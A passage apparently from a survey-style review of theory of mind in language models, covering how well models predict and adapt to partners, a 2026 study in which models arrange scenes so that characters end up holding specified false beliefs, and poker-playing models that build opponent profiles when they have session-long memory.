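The reasoning model adapted very well to the fixed partner, although its stated predictions were poor. Against a partner whose moves depended on the previous round, its regret in the same game rose to 0.91. A model can therefore predict a partner well without adapting well, or the reverse.

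A recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still describes this gap between knowing and doing, but it may be closing in stronger models. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual false-belief task. They told models which beliefs the characters should end up with, and the models had to produce those beliefs by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than the human participants. For false beliefs, most models did worse at this than at answering questions about the same kinds of situation, but GPT-5 did about equally well at both.

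The characters in these tasks only watch and go where the model sends them, so the model never has to revise its view of a partner. Poker opponents make their own decisions. *Readable Minds* (2026) reports that language models playing long sessions of Texas Hold'em gradually built detailed accounts of how their opponents played, but only when they had memory that lasted the whole session. An assistant with no memory between conversations would have to work out what Ana knows about yeast each time she came back.
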